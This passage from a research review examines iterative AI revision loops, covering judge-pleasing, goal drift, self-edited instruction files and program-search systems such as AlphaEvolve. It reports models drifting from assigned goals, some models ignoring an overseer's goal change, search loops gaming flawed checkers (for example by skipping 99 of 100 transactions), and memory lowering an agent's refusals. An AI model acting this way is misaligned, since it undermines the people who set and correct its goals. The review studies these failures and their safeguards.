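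Whether a weakness was resolved depended more on its kind than on the number of rounds. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 in the idea itself. This was partly because Vats and colleagues had told it to keep the central contribution fixed. Even so, an easily swayed reviewer would have dropped more of its objections about novelty after five rounds of polishing.

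*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also provides evidence of real improvement. A single revision guided by a judge raised scores from a separate grading model by 1.1 to 22.8 points in all eight settings. The judge wrote its feedback without access to the rubric, so the criteria were less likely to leak to the writer. However, a single round gives the writer little opportunity to adapt to the judge.

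*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) had models revise patent drafts for four rounds. Scores for the drafts of a model with little reasoning time rose from 5.43 to 6.71 with the judge's feedback and to 6.33 without it. A patent attorney separately scored 22 drafts. The attorney's overall scores were on average 1.85 points lower than the judge's, but the two gave the drafts broadly similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.72.

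Agreement depended heavily on the criterion, with a correlation of 0.83 for the quality of the figures but only 0.10 for the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects. As with grammar and depth in the essays, the judge was more reliable on features directly visible in the draft. A loop could therefore raise the score for claims without any improvement that the attorney would recognise. The paper does not report whether the attorney's scores rose from one round to the next, which would be a more direct test.

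Real improvement seems most likely when feedback leads to work that can fail, such as running a missing experiment or getting a broken script to run. Pleasing the grader is a greater danger when the judge can't verify what the text claims, as with the invented friend or the false AI statements.

Adding more model judges only partly solves this, because they share tastes. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, model reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Each of these studies would need a different kind of independent scoring:

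| Study | Scoring that would help separate the two explanations |
|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, essays | Current models in the loop, and raters who see the seed and can ask the applicant what is true |
| Anthropic, web pages | Designers comparing early, middle and late pages blind, and visitors trying to complete tasks on them |
| Alexander, data science | Statisticians who check the main finding against the data, without using the writer's rubric |
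| Zhu and Wang, economics | Economists scoring first and final drafts without knowing which is which |
| Vats and colleagues, rejected papers | Human reviewers for papers revised with and without the model reviewer |
| Koike-Akino and colleagues, patents | Several attorneys scoring the first and last draft of each patent |

The data science study may be the easiest to extend, because Alexander has published replication materials. Statisticians could start with the projects whose scores rose most and check whether the later versions reach sounder conclusions.

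## Can the goal itself change during a long loop?

The rubric in the college essay experiment left out whether the stories were true, but it stayed the same in every round. In a long loop, the goal that guides the revisions can change too. The model can lose track of the goal if the prompt no longer contains the landlord's request for a notice that tenants can read while walking past. A subgoal can also replace the original goal. For example, the landlord might ask for a warmer tone so that tenants cooperate, and in later rounds the model might keep making the notice warmer whether or not that helps. The model can also rewrite the text that states the goal. If it keeps a file of guidelines for the notice, it could change "no more than 30 words" to "as long as necessary" and then follow the new rule in every later round.

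The best evidence on lost and displaced goals comes from agents that carry out multi-step tasks. These agents do not revise documents, so the results apply only partly to revision loops.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike and colleagues put four models in charge of a fictional investment fund. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context, gave each model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Every simulated quarter, the model received new prices and bought or sold stocks. Low emissions and high profits required different stocks, so each purchase showed which goal the model was pursuing.

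In one version, news stories and emails pushed the model towards a competing goal without telling it to switch. For example, an email might argue that higher profits would help pension funds. In another version, the model had to pursue profit until the fund reached a set size and then return to cutting emissions. This tested whether a subgoal would take over. The hardest version combined the two.

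The drift score compares each run with a baseline run that had no pressure and no subgoal:

drift through action = φ(baseline) − φ(test)

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the model invested in stocks that suited its original goal. A model that invests 80% this way in the baseline and 60% in the test scores 0.2, and negative scores count as zero. A separate score for inaction measures how much of the portfolio remains in stocks that the model bought for the subgoal and should since have sold.

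When the prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted under pressure. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a reminder that this was the model's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. But the reminder did not prevent most models from drifting after they had pursued a subgoal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift through action in all 240 of its subgoal runs, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few stocks it should have sold. In general, the models drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones.

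To test whether the models drifted simply because the goal was too far back in the context, the researchers replaced the subgoal phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower for nearly every model. In another test, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of random replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but the evidence is tentative because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

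### Taking over from a weaker agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeats the simulation with newer models and a score that lets a model recover:

drift(t) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (G(t) − O(t)) / B(t)

G(t) is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal at quarter t, O(t) is the money in stocks that suit the other goal, and B(t) is the total budget. The score is 0 if all the money serves the assigned goal and 1 if it all serves the other.

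The newer models had the goal of maximising profit, and their drift stayed at or close to zero over 30 quarters of environmental pressure. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted. The researchers then gave the other models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them manage the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further after taking over. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

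The task was harder when the inherited record included a 32-quarter subgoal. Only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most other models invested new money correctly but did not sell the stocks they inherited, although their instructions were to use the entire budget, including current holdings.

Some of this apparent drift may reflect confusion about what the goal required. When the researchers removed the explicit rule about current holdings, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully. The setting also matters, since most models recovered from an inherited record in a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to put patients in order. All the models tested are at least a year old, and there appear to be no published results for the strongest current ones.

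### From trades to drafts

A draft, like a trading history, records earlier choices, and a model may continue those choices because they are already there. Models are known to carry over errors in a draft this way, sometimes even after identifying them. The unsold stocks suggest that a model may also leave the results of earlier choices in place after the original goal is restored. Suppose the landlord sees after five rounds that the notice has become an apology, and puts the original request back in the prompt. The model might move the hours to the top, as requested, but leave three sentences of regret below them. To prevent this, the landlord could ask the model to delete anything that does not serve the request.

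The simulation differs from revision loops in other ways. The trading record appeared in the context as the agent's own past actions, whereas a revision prompt presents the draft as text to change. The simulation also steadily pushed the agent towards a single rival goal. Most revision loops do not, although a critic whose feedback in every round is to add warmth might have the same effect.

The biggest difference is that the agents always had their goal in the prompt, while a model in a memoryless loop no longer sees the original request. The test with the repeated token suggests that a goal can be far back in the context without much harm, but it didn't cover cases where the goal is missing.

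Asking the model what its goal is provides an easy but partial check for drift. When Arike and colleagues did this at the end of their hardest runs, the answers matched the drift scores. GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal in most runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. But the newer models that were given a record that already showed drift often named the right goal and still failed to pursue it. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that the model is still pursuing its goal, though a wrong one is a clear warning.

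A direct test would have a weak model revise a set of notices for ten rounds, then give the results and the original request to a strong model for further revision. A second copy of the strong model would start from the unrevised notices instead. If the strong model's final notices met fewer of the original requirements when it started from the weak model's drafts, the drift would have carried over.

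### When the instructions are part of the loop

Many agents keep files that they read at the start of every session, such as instructions, notes on past work or a description of their own character. If an agent can edit these files, its own output helps determine what it does next. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) describes a "ratchet" in such systems, where undoing an edit does not undo everything that followed from it.

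Tallam tested this with GPT-4.1 mini. The original self-description told the agent to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. The edited one told it to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. While the edited version was in place, the agent received five messages from a user who wanted speed, and could save them to its memory. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memory alone. The agent gave advice on five risky decisions, such as what to do about a suspicious payment request, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 7:

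| Self-description | Saved memories | Decisive style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | No | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | No | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful, restored | Yes | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the score for decisive style by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after the original description was restored.

It is less clear that the edited description caused the lasting change. The user's messages included "our team hates long analysis" and a request to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. An agent that kept the careful description throughout might have become just as decisive after saving the same messages, but the experiment didn't include such a comparison group. An agent that remembers what its user asked for may also be working as intended. Still, the result shows that restoring an instruction file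 may not restore the agent's behaviour if its memory stays the same. The test covered one family of models and five tasks.

Memory can also weaken a goal that nobody has edited. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied a coding agent that summarised useful strategies from its own past work. After three rounds of ordinary software tasks, the researchers put those strategies in the agent's prompt and asked it for harmful code. It refused 54.4% of the requests, down from 99.4% before it had any strategies. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights had not changed. These figures alone don't show whether particular strategies caused the fall in refusals or whether a prompt full of coding advice would have had the same effect.

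In another of their tests, agents with a record of past successes tended to replace the real goal with whatever had earned good ratings. A customer service agent, for example, might learn that refunds please customers and start offering them to people who haven't asked. The researchers wrote 40 such cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of them, leading models of the time chose the action that matched past successes over the one that served the people involved. Because the researchers wrote the records by hand, this figure doesn't show how often a real memory would become so misleading.

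### Losing the instructions all at once

When a model rewrites a file of instructions, it can lose most of the file in one step. Zhang and colleagues call this "context collapse". In their example, an agent's notes shrank to 122 tokens, and the agent then performed worse than it did with no notes.

That example comes from a single run of Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model rewrites its notes in full after each task. The method still averaged 65.5 on what appears to be the same set of tasks, slightly above the 63.7 without notes, so the collapse was severe but did not make the notes useless overall. A good average is less reassuring for a file that states a goal, because one bad rewrite can permanently delete a requirement.

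Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to replace full rewrites of the notes with small, separate entries. Each entry holds one strategy, fact or common mistake, along with an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or done harm. After a task, one copy of the model identifies lessons, and another writes a few new entries. A later step removes near-duplicates. The agent's average score across four measures of success at using simulated apps, such as email, was 59.5 with this method, 51.9 with full rewrites and 42.4 without notes.

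Small additions protect existing entries, but they don't ensure that new ones are right. On a task of labelling terms in financial documents, the model scored 70.7% without notes. When it could check its work against correct answers, small additions raised this to 76.7%. Without the answers, it scored 67.3% with small additions and 68.3% with full rewrites, both lower than without notes, probably because it was basing its notes on its own mistakes.

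A goal can also lose its influence on the model even if its wording stays the same. The landlord's file might still include "no more than 30 words" after a dozen later entries have added requests for reassurance, background and thanks. A model that tries to satisfy all of them will probably exceed the limit. Keeping the original request in a separate file that the loop cannot edit, with a rule that the request overrides everything else, would guard against this better than only allowing the loop to add entries.

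### Models that write their own principles

Stroganov ran the most detailed recent experiment on models that rewrite their own instructions. Each of the 54 runs began with an empty system prompt. The model drafted instructions for itself, tested them in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted the draft, rejected it or declared itself finished. Stroganov asked the model to make itself better in some runs and happier in others, and gave it no goal in a third group.

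Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of all six models, usually from the first version. The paper describes these values as stable, but the wording was less stable. The researcher tracked words for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. In 22 of the 54 runs, the words for at least one of these values disappeared after appearing in an earlier version. Losing the words doesn't necessarily change behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one set of instructions from 269 words to eight ("Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together.") and found no loss of ability in its own tests.

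The opposite also happened, with the text changing continually while the answers stayed much the same. Stroganov took a sample of the adopted changes and had each model answer the same question under the old and new instructions. The model then compared the answers without knowing which was which, and a preference counted only if it held when the answers swapped places:

| Model | Comparisons | New version better | Old version better | No clear difference |
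|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o revised its instructions 101 times in one run and justified the changes as significant improvements, but none of the sampled changes made a difference that it could reliably detect. GPT-5.1's changes more often made its answers worse, mainly because the answers became longer and less concrete. Most of Claude's gains came from the first version of its instructions, which it compared with having no instructions.

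Each model judged its own answers, so the table doesn't show whether a person would agree. The empty starting prompt is a bigger limitation for studying drift, because the models had no original principles to abandon. The experiment shows which values they write down, but gives little evidence of whether they would preserve someone else's.

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) addresses that question more directly because its agents started with assigned values, such as openness or conservation. When agents could edit their values in every iteration, the performance differences between groups shrank about threefold. Performance fell for openness, which had been among the best starting points, and rose for conservation, which had been among the worst. One explanation is that the agents edited their values towards a common middle, which would mean that assigned principles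 lose influence over time. But performance is only an indirect measure of values, since agents with quite different values can score the same.

In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) placed 25 characters, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each character had a fixed original profile and an editable copy, and saw both whenever it reflected on its experiences. Over nine runs, the characters added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of which concerned self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

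The researchers also varied how much had to happen before a character could reflect. Of the 25 characters in each run, 5 changed their profiles at the lowest threshold, 2 at the middle one and 1 at the highest. This is weak evidence because there was only one run at each threshold, but it fits the idea that more chances to edit lead to more edits. Ng and colleagues caution that showing both profiles may itself suggest that change is expected. They also measured only what characters wrote about themselves, which may differ from how they acted.

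### A constitution revised six times

In an informal experiment posted online, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised an AI constitution, a document of principles for how a model should behave. The first version was a reconstruction of Anthropic's principles. In each of six rounds, Claude applied the constitution to 25 situations, collected critiques from 13 "expert evaluators" and made changes. Satisfaction reportedly rose from 47% to 85%.

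Claude played all 13 evaluators, including a safety researcher, a cultural anthropologist and a sceptic about evidence. The write-up acknowledges this and recommends tests with real people and other models.

The reported rise from 47% to 85% is also unreliable. The 85% is the share of evaluators who were satisfied, 11 out of 13. The 47% can't be the same measure, because none of the 13 was satisfied at the start. The standard changed during the loop as well. In the early rounds, the safety researcher wanted more warnings and another evaluator wanted fewer, so the text went back and forth. In the sixth round, the evaluators got new instructions to rate whether the evidence had persuaded them, regardless of whether they were happy with the result. The share who were satisfied then rose from 54% to 77%. The constitution had changed too, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came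 from the new question.

The experiment's hypothesis was that convergence among the evaluators would be evidence that the principles describe real patterns in human life, because the evaluators would keep disagreeing if the principles were only cultural preferences. But one model wrote the text, played every evaluator and chose the changes, so agreement could reflect that model's habits. The same problem affects the finding that all 13 evaluators kept the strictest rules, such as the ban on helping with biological weapons. Claude's training already discourages such help, and playing a different character may not remove that influence.

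Convergence would be stronger evidence for the principles if several unrelated models arrived at the same ones from different constitutions, and stronger still if panels of people from different cultures did so independently. Even then, they could all agree on something false.

### When the goal ought to change

Some changes of goal are improvements. The landlord might ask for a cheerful notice about a three-hour repair, then learn during the revisions that the water will be unsafe to drink for a day afterwards. A loop that kept to the original request would produce a well-written, cheerful notice when the tenants need a safety warning.

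In the emergency room simulation, the assigned goal was to treat insured patients before uninsured ones, and the drift score rose when an agent put the sickest patients first. Many people would consider that drift an improvement. The score is a useful measure of how far an agent departs from an instruction, but it doesn't measure whether the instruction should have been followed.

This does not mean a model should quietly substitute a better goal. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that an AI constitution must be able to change as values and circumstances do, but openly and traceably. It adds that those who write a constitution cannot make it legitimate on their own, and that the people it affects should have a say. Similarly, a model revising the landlord's notice can point out that the water will be unsafe, ask whether the notice should become a warning, and let the landlord decide.

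A legitimate change usually starts with a reason that someone can check, such as a new fact or a contradiction in the request. A person with the authority to change the goal then approves the change before the loop starts working towards it. With drift, the new aim tends to appear in the text first, and any justification comes later. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the landlord would have accepted the change at the beginning. A landlord who knew about the unsafe water would have asked for a warning, but probably not for a notice about how much the management cares.

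Many small changes can add up to one that nobody approved, even if someone approved each step. Tallam considers this the main danger in agents that modify themselves. If the landlord compares each version only with the one before, ten acceptable edits could turn a notice about water into a newsletter. The landlord can see the total change by comparing each version with the original request and recording every agreed change to that request.

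A model can also fail in the opposite way, by pursuing the old goal after a person has changed it. *Inherited Goal Drift* tested this by having models pursue profit for 15 quarters and then changing the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. A landlord who wants to turn the notice into a safety warning may therefore do better to start a new loop than to change the instructions halfway through the old one.

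## When does a long loop keep improving its seed?

Some loops run for hundreds of rounds and end with something far better than the seed. The best-documented ones revise programs and rely on an outside check, usually another program that runs each version and measures the result.

An outside check can supply information that the text doesn't contain, and it can give the loop a reason to reject a worse version. Suppose a model changes the day in the landlord's notice from Tuesday to Thursday. A program that compares the notice with the plumber's booking could report that the booking is for Tuesday. Even if it reported only that the new version was wrong, the loop could return to the old one.

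If C is the new candidate and S is the score from the check, a loop that rejects worse versions follows the rule

V(t+1) = C if S(C) > S(V(t)), and otherwise V(t)

Under this rule the score can't fall, however poor the model's suggestions are. If only one suggestion in ten is an improvement, a loop without a check will mostly accumulate damage. With a reliable check, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one improvement (1 − 0.9²⁰), and the failed attempts waste only time and money.

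### The Mirror Loop

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) compared loops with and without an outside check. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash each produced 48 sequences of ten rounds on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. In half the sequences, the model saw only its previous answer and an instruction to improve it. In the other half, it also received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation, a fact or the result of running code.

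Without the check, neighbouring versions became more and more alike, as measured by edit distance:

| Model | Change in rounds 1–2 | Change in rounds 6–7 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.172 | 0.071 | 59% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.143 | 0.023 | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.265 | 0.167 | 37% |
| Average | 0.193 | 0.087 | 55% |

Accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly on arithmetic and code, where there was a right answer. The models' revisions improved how the answers read but didn't correct the errors in them.

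The shrinking changes between rounds are weaker evidence of failure than the flat accuracy. The scientific abstracts that GPT-5.5 revised also changed less each round, yet they seemed to improve. The models were told not to add new information, which may explain some of the decline. Many sequences also never fully settled. Only 9 of GPT-4o mini's 24 sequences without a check met the paper's definition of a plateau.

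In the sequences with a check, the amount of change rose by 28%, from 0.148 in the second round to 0.190 in the fourth. The paper gives no matching figure for accuracy, and a model that works a new fact into its answer has to alter the text whether or not the answer improves. The experiment therefore shows that one check can make a stalled loop start changing its answers again, but not that it makes them more accurate.

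DeVilling interprets the results as a structural limit on self-correction that models from different companies share. That goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from a single-author study of three small, older models. More recent models have corrected their own answers to logic problems without outside help. *Why LLMs can’t self-correct without grounding*, DeVilling's online summary, is more cautious. It predicts that reflection without new information will stall, but does not call all reflection useless, and it notes that the larger models of the time had not been tested.

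### Search from a seed program

If a program can score each version, a loop can produce many variants of a seed, keep the best ones and build on them. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes an early example. A short seed program prompted GPT-4 for several improvements to a piece of code and returned the one with the highest score. The researchers then gave this program its own code to improve, and scored each new version by how well it improved other programs.

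The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

1. A person supplies a seed program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring function.
2. The system picks a program from its database to improve, along with others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. A model proposes edits, usually as passages of code to find and their replacements.
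4. The system applies the edits, runs the new program and scores it.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score, and the process repeats from step 2.

The seed can be very crude, such as a function that always returns the same number. In one case, the seed was a standard optimisation program that searched for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. After 15 successive changes, the program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of its kind, from 1969, needs 49. The scoring function rounded the numbers in each proposed method to whole or half numbers before checking it, so an approximately correct method could not pass.

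AlphaEvolve also improved the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The loop scored each rule in a simulator using past workloads, and the researchers then tested the best one on recent workloads that the loop had not seen. Real use is a much stronger test than a high score inside the loop, and after Google adopted the rule, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity that would otherwise have been wasted.

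More recent loops also run their own experiments. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) keeps a database of programs, as AlphaEvolve does, but lets an agent try things out before it submits a program for scoring. *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes research agents that propose a change to a machine-learning project, run the experiment, and decide what to try next. Each agent had 40 attempts at each of six projects. In preliminary results, letting agents carry lessons from one project to another helped on four projects, made almost no difference on one, and did harm on one.

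Jaiswal also used such a loop to train simulated robots, with mixed success. On a drawer-opening task, the agent fixed a flaw in the reward (the score that training tries to raise), which produced the best robot of the run. The loop rejected the further changes it tried, so it stopped improving without getting worse. On a plug-insertion task, one change raised the peak success rate from 0.78% to 1.17%. The next change increased the reward but lowered the success rate, so a loop that selected changes by reward alone would have kept it.

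The evidence is mixed on how much of the success comes from the loop. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did much worse on two problems when every attempt started from the original seed. But *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each. One method was to ask a model for many independent programs and keep the best one. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate search system, on four problems. A second method showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, good or bad, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

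ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so some of these results could be luck. The simple methods also fell far short of AlphaEvolve on the problem of fitting as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions. They fit 438, while AlphaEvolve, probably with a much larger budget, fit 593. Building on earlier versions seems to matter a great deal for some problems and very little for others. The simple methods still had an outside check, because a program scored every attempt.

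### Why keep an archive?

A basic revision loop always continues from the last version. A stricter one keeps a single version and replaces it only when a new one scores higher. A loop with an archive keeps many versions, including lower-scoring ones, and can return to any of them.

The difference matters when a program has to get worse before it gets better. Woolf's third revision, for example, was slower than the second but came just before the much faster fourth. A champion loop would have discarded the third, while an archive could have kept it as a starting point. It is unclear whether the fourth depended on anything in the third.

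*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduced an archive for coding agents that rewrite their own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method so that agents could also rewrite the part that produces the rewrites. An agent was more likely to be the parent of the next version if it performed well, and less likely if it already had many working descendants. When the researchers removed the archive, so that each new agent replaced the one before, the agents made little or no progress. An archive may be especially useful here because an agent that damages its own code may also become worse at repairing it.

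A loop can keep improving its seed without an archive. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a loop that kept only the best candidate and made one model call per round. The loop broke ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known ways to pack circles, for a total of $28. A separate program verified each packing.

A long search also involves less repeated revision than its length suggests. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four search systems. The typical winning program was six edits away from its seed in mathematics and four in competitive programming, and most of the other rounds explored branches that were dead ends. These runs are quite different from revising one text 100 times in a row, because an error in one branch does not harm the others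 and only the few edits behind the winner affect the result.

Even with a score to guide them, the models often restored code they had deleted. In the typical run, about 30% of the lines a model added were identical to lines that earlier edits in the same branch had deleted. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Some of the late gains also came from simply adjusting numbers in the code. An ordinary tuning program took the code from the middle of a run and had 24 tries at adjusting its numbers. It matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases.

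### Where one programmer uses loops

In *The Coming Loop*, an essay from June 2026, the programmer Armin Ronacher discusses software that keeps sending a coding agent back to work after the agent signals that it is finished. Ronacher finds that this works very well for some jobs, including porting a program (translating it into another programming language), making code faster, scanning for security flaws, and exploring a problem and reporting on it. Ronacher has ported a project this way.

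In most of these jobs, the loop either transforms existing code or produces something nobody needs to keep. It can check a port against the original and a speed experiment by measuring the speed. Ronacher thinks an inexact check, such as another model's judgement, can also be enough to keep the loop going, and that whether the code has to last matters more than whether a program can measure the goal.

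Ronacher has had little success with loops for code that has to last. Models tend to respond to an error by adding a defence where it appeared. For example, if a program fails because a saved file contains an impossible date, a model might make the program substitute today's date. A better fix would be to prevent the program from saving impossible dates. If each round adds another small defence, the code looks more robust but becomes harder to understand.

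This is one programmer's experience, and Ronacher presents it partly as a matter of taste. But it fits the refactoring experiment in which agents kept adding structure to programs that were already clean. It also points to a weakness of tests as an outside check, because both fixes for the impossible date could pass the same tests, and a loop that keeps any passing version could keep the worse one.

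### A check only covers what somebody wrote down

A test compares a program's behaviour with a written specification, and a proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement exactly as written. Neither can show that the specification or statement expresses what the person wanted. If the landlord's brief gives the wrong day, a program that checks notices against the brief will reject every notice that gives the right day.

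A strong search can also find gaps in the specification. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three search methods on the standard problem of scheduling 100 database transactions to finish as quickly as possible. The checker made sure that no transaction appeared twice in a schedule, but not that all 100 appeared. The highest-scoring program scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. It scored 21,277, while the best program that scheduled all 100 scored 4,386.

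Only 2 of that method's 40 runs ended this way, so a researcher who ran it once would probably have missed the problem. The problem was harder to spot in another method's best program because it dropped only about 45 of 300 transactions across three workloads. More searching gives a loop more chances to find both better programs and flaws in the scoring.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports similar difficulties in applying AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. For example, if a condition had to hold everywhere but the scoring program checked it only at certain points, AlphaEvolve could find a solution that met it at those points and broke it in between.

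Hidden tests can reveal some of these failures. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored competition programs on hidden tests, two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, so their higher public scores did not carry over. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. But hidden tests come from the same specification as the public ones, so if nobody thought to require that every transaction run, the hidden tests may omit that requirement too.

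Writing a good specification can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A better formulation can also matter more than a better search. On one mathematical problem, every method that Gideoni and colleagues tried lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After they rewrote the problem so that the search covered more kinds of solution, every method reached 0.3482. The loops did not make that change themselves because they could not edit the problem statement.

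### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

**Restating the brief each round** takes little effort, but the evidence that it helps is indirect. In Novikov and colleagues' tests, AlphaEvolve did worse on both problems when the prompt left out background about the problem. But that background can include equations and research papers, which is much more than a brief, and the scoring function enforced the goal with or without it. A firm reminder of the goal also nearly eliminated drift in the simulated fund managers, except after they had pursued a subgoal. Nobody appears to have tested adding only the original request to a memoryless loop that drifts.

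**Keeping the best version** has the strongest support, at least when a program can measure quality. Its main weakness is that the loop also keeps versions that score well by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Random error also inflates the highest score. If ten versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 points too high.

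Gideoni and colleagues saw this when they searched for programs that combine several model calls to solve competition mathematics problems. The searches picked winners based on three evaluations, and the winners scored lower when the researchers evaluated them ten times. All the winners did worse than a simple majority vote. Rescoring the winner on new cases, as Google did with its scheduling rule, reduces this risk.

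Essays and notices rarely have a score reliable enough to trust this much, and model evaluators have the weaknesses described earlier. Saving every version still helps because a person can return to an earlier one, as Johnson did with the blog post.

**Local edits** are supported by tests of single repairs and of agents' notes, but not by long loops that revise prose. In program search, Gideoni and colleagues found no clear cost advantage to ShinkaEvolve's use of edits over full rewrites, but they did not test whether edits preserve more of the seed.

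A stronger safeguard is to lock whatever must not change. Google's new scheduling rule could only rank machines that the existing system had already found suitable for a job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but not send a job to a machine unable to run it. The landlord could also lock the day, hours and phone number, and let the model rewrite the rest. But locking too much can limit improvement. AlphaEvolve found worse multiplication methods when it could change only one part of the seed program.

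**Fresh restarts** have had a direct test, and the results vary widely. Oved and colleagues ran each search method 40 times for 200 rounds with GPT-5 mini, then calculated the best way to divide a smaller budget of about 800 attempts:

| Search method | Serving AI models | Sending data between clouds | Scheduling transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4 runs of 196 rounds | 6 runs of 134 | 4 runs of 198 |
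| OpenEvolve | 36 runs of 22 rounds | 5 runs of 162 | 13 runs of 60 |
| AdaEvolve | 7 runs of 115 rounds | 7 runs of 114 | 19 runs of 40 |

On the first task, EvoX did best with a few long runs and OpenEvolve with many short ones. The last column is less reliable, because AdaEvolve's best runs there were the ones that skipped 99 transactions. AdaEvolve's better results with short runs may partly reflect how quickly it found the flaw.

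Combining revision with independent attempts can also work. When Jaiswal had models revise images to match complicated descriptions, two separate runs of eight rounds did slightly better than one run of 16 rounds or 16 independent attempts. The only reliable way to find the best split is to try several. Someone must also choose between the results, by a score, by voting when answers can match, or by reading them.

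**Review by a person** is the only one of these safeguards that can catch a mistake in the brief, but it has been tested the least as part of a loop. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. In one case, telling it that a construction of a certain size was possible led it to find constructions it had previously missed. This evidence comes from the researchers' experience rather than a controlled comparison, and it concerns advice to the model more than review of its output.

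No experiment appears to have run long loops with and without human review and compared how well the results serve the original goal. For now, the case for review rests on gaps in automatic checks and on advice from people such as Ronacher, who warns that programmers increasingly accept code they can't fully explain. The landlord can compare two notices in seconds, but a programmer with thousands of changed lines to read may approve them because the tests pass, in which case the review catches nothing the tests missed.
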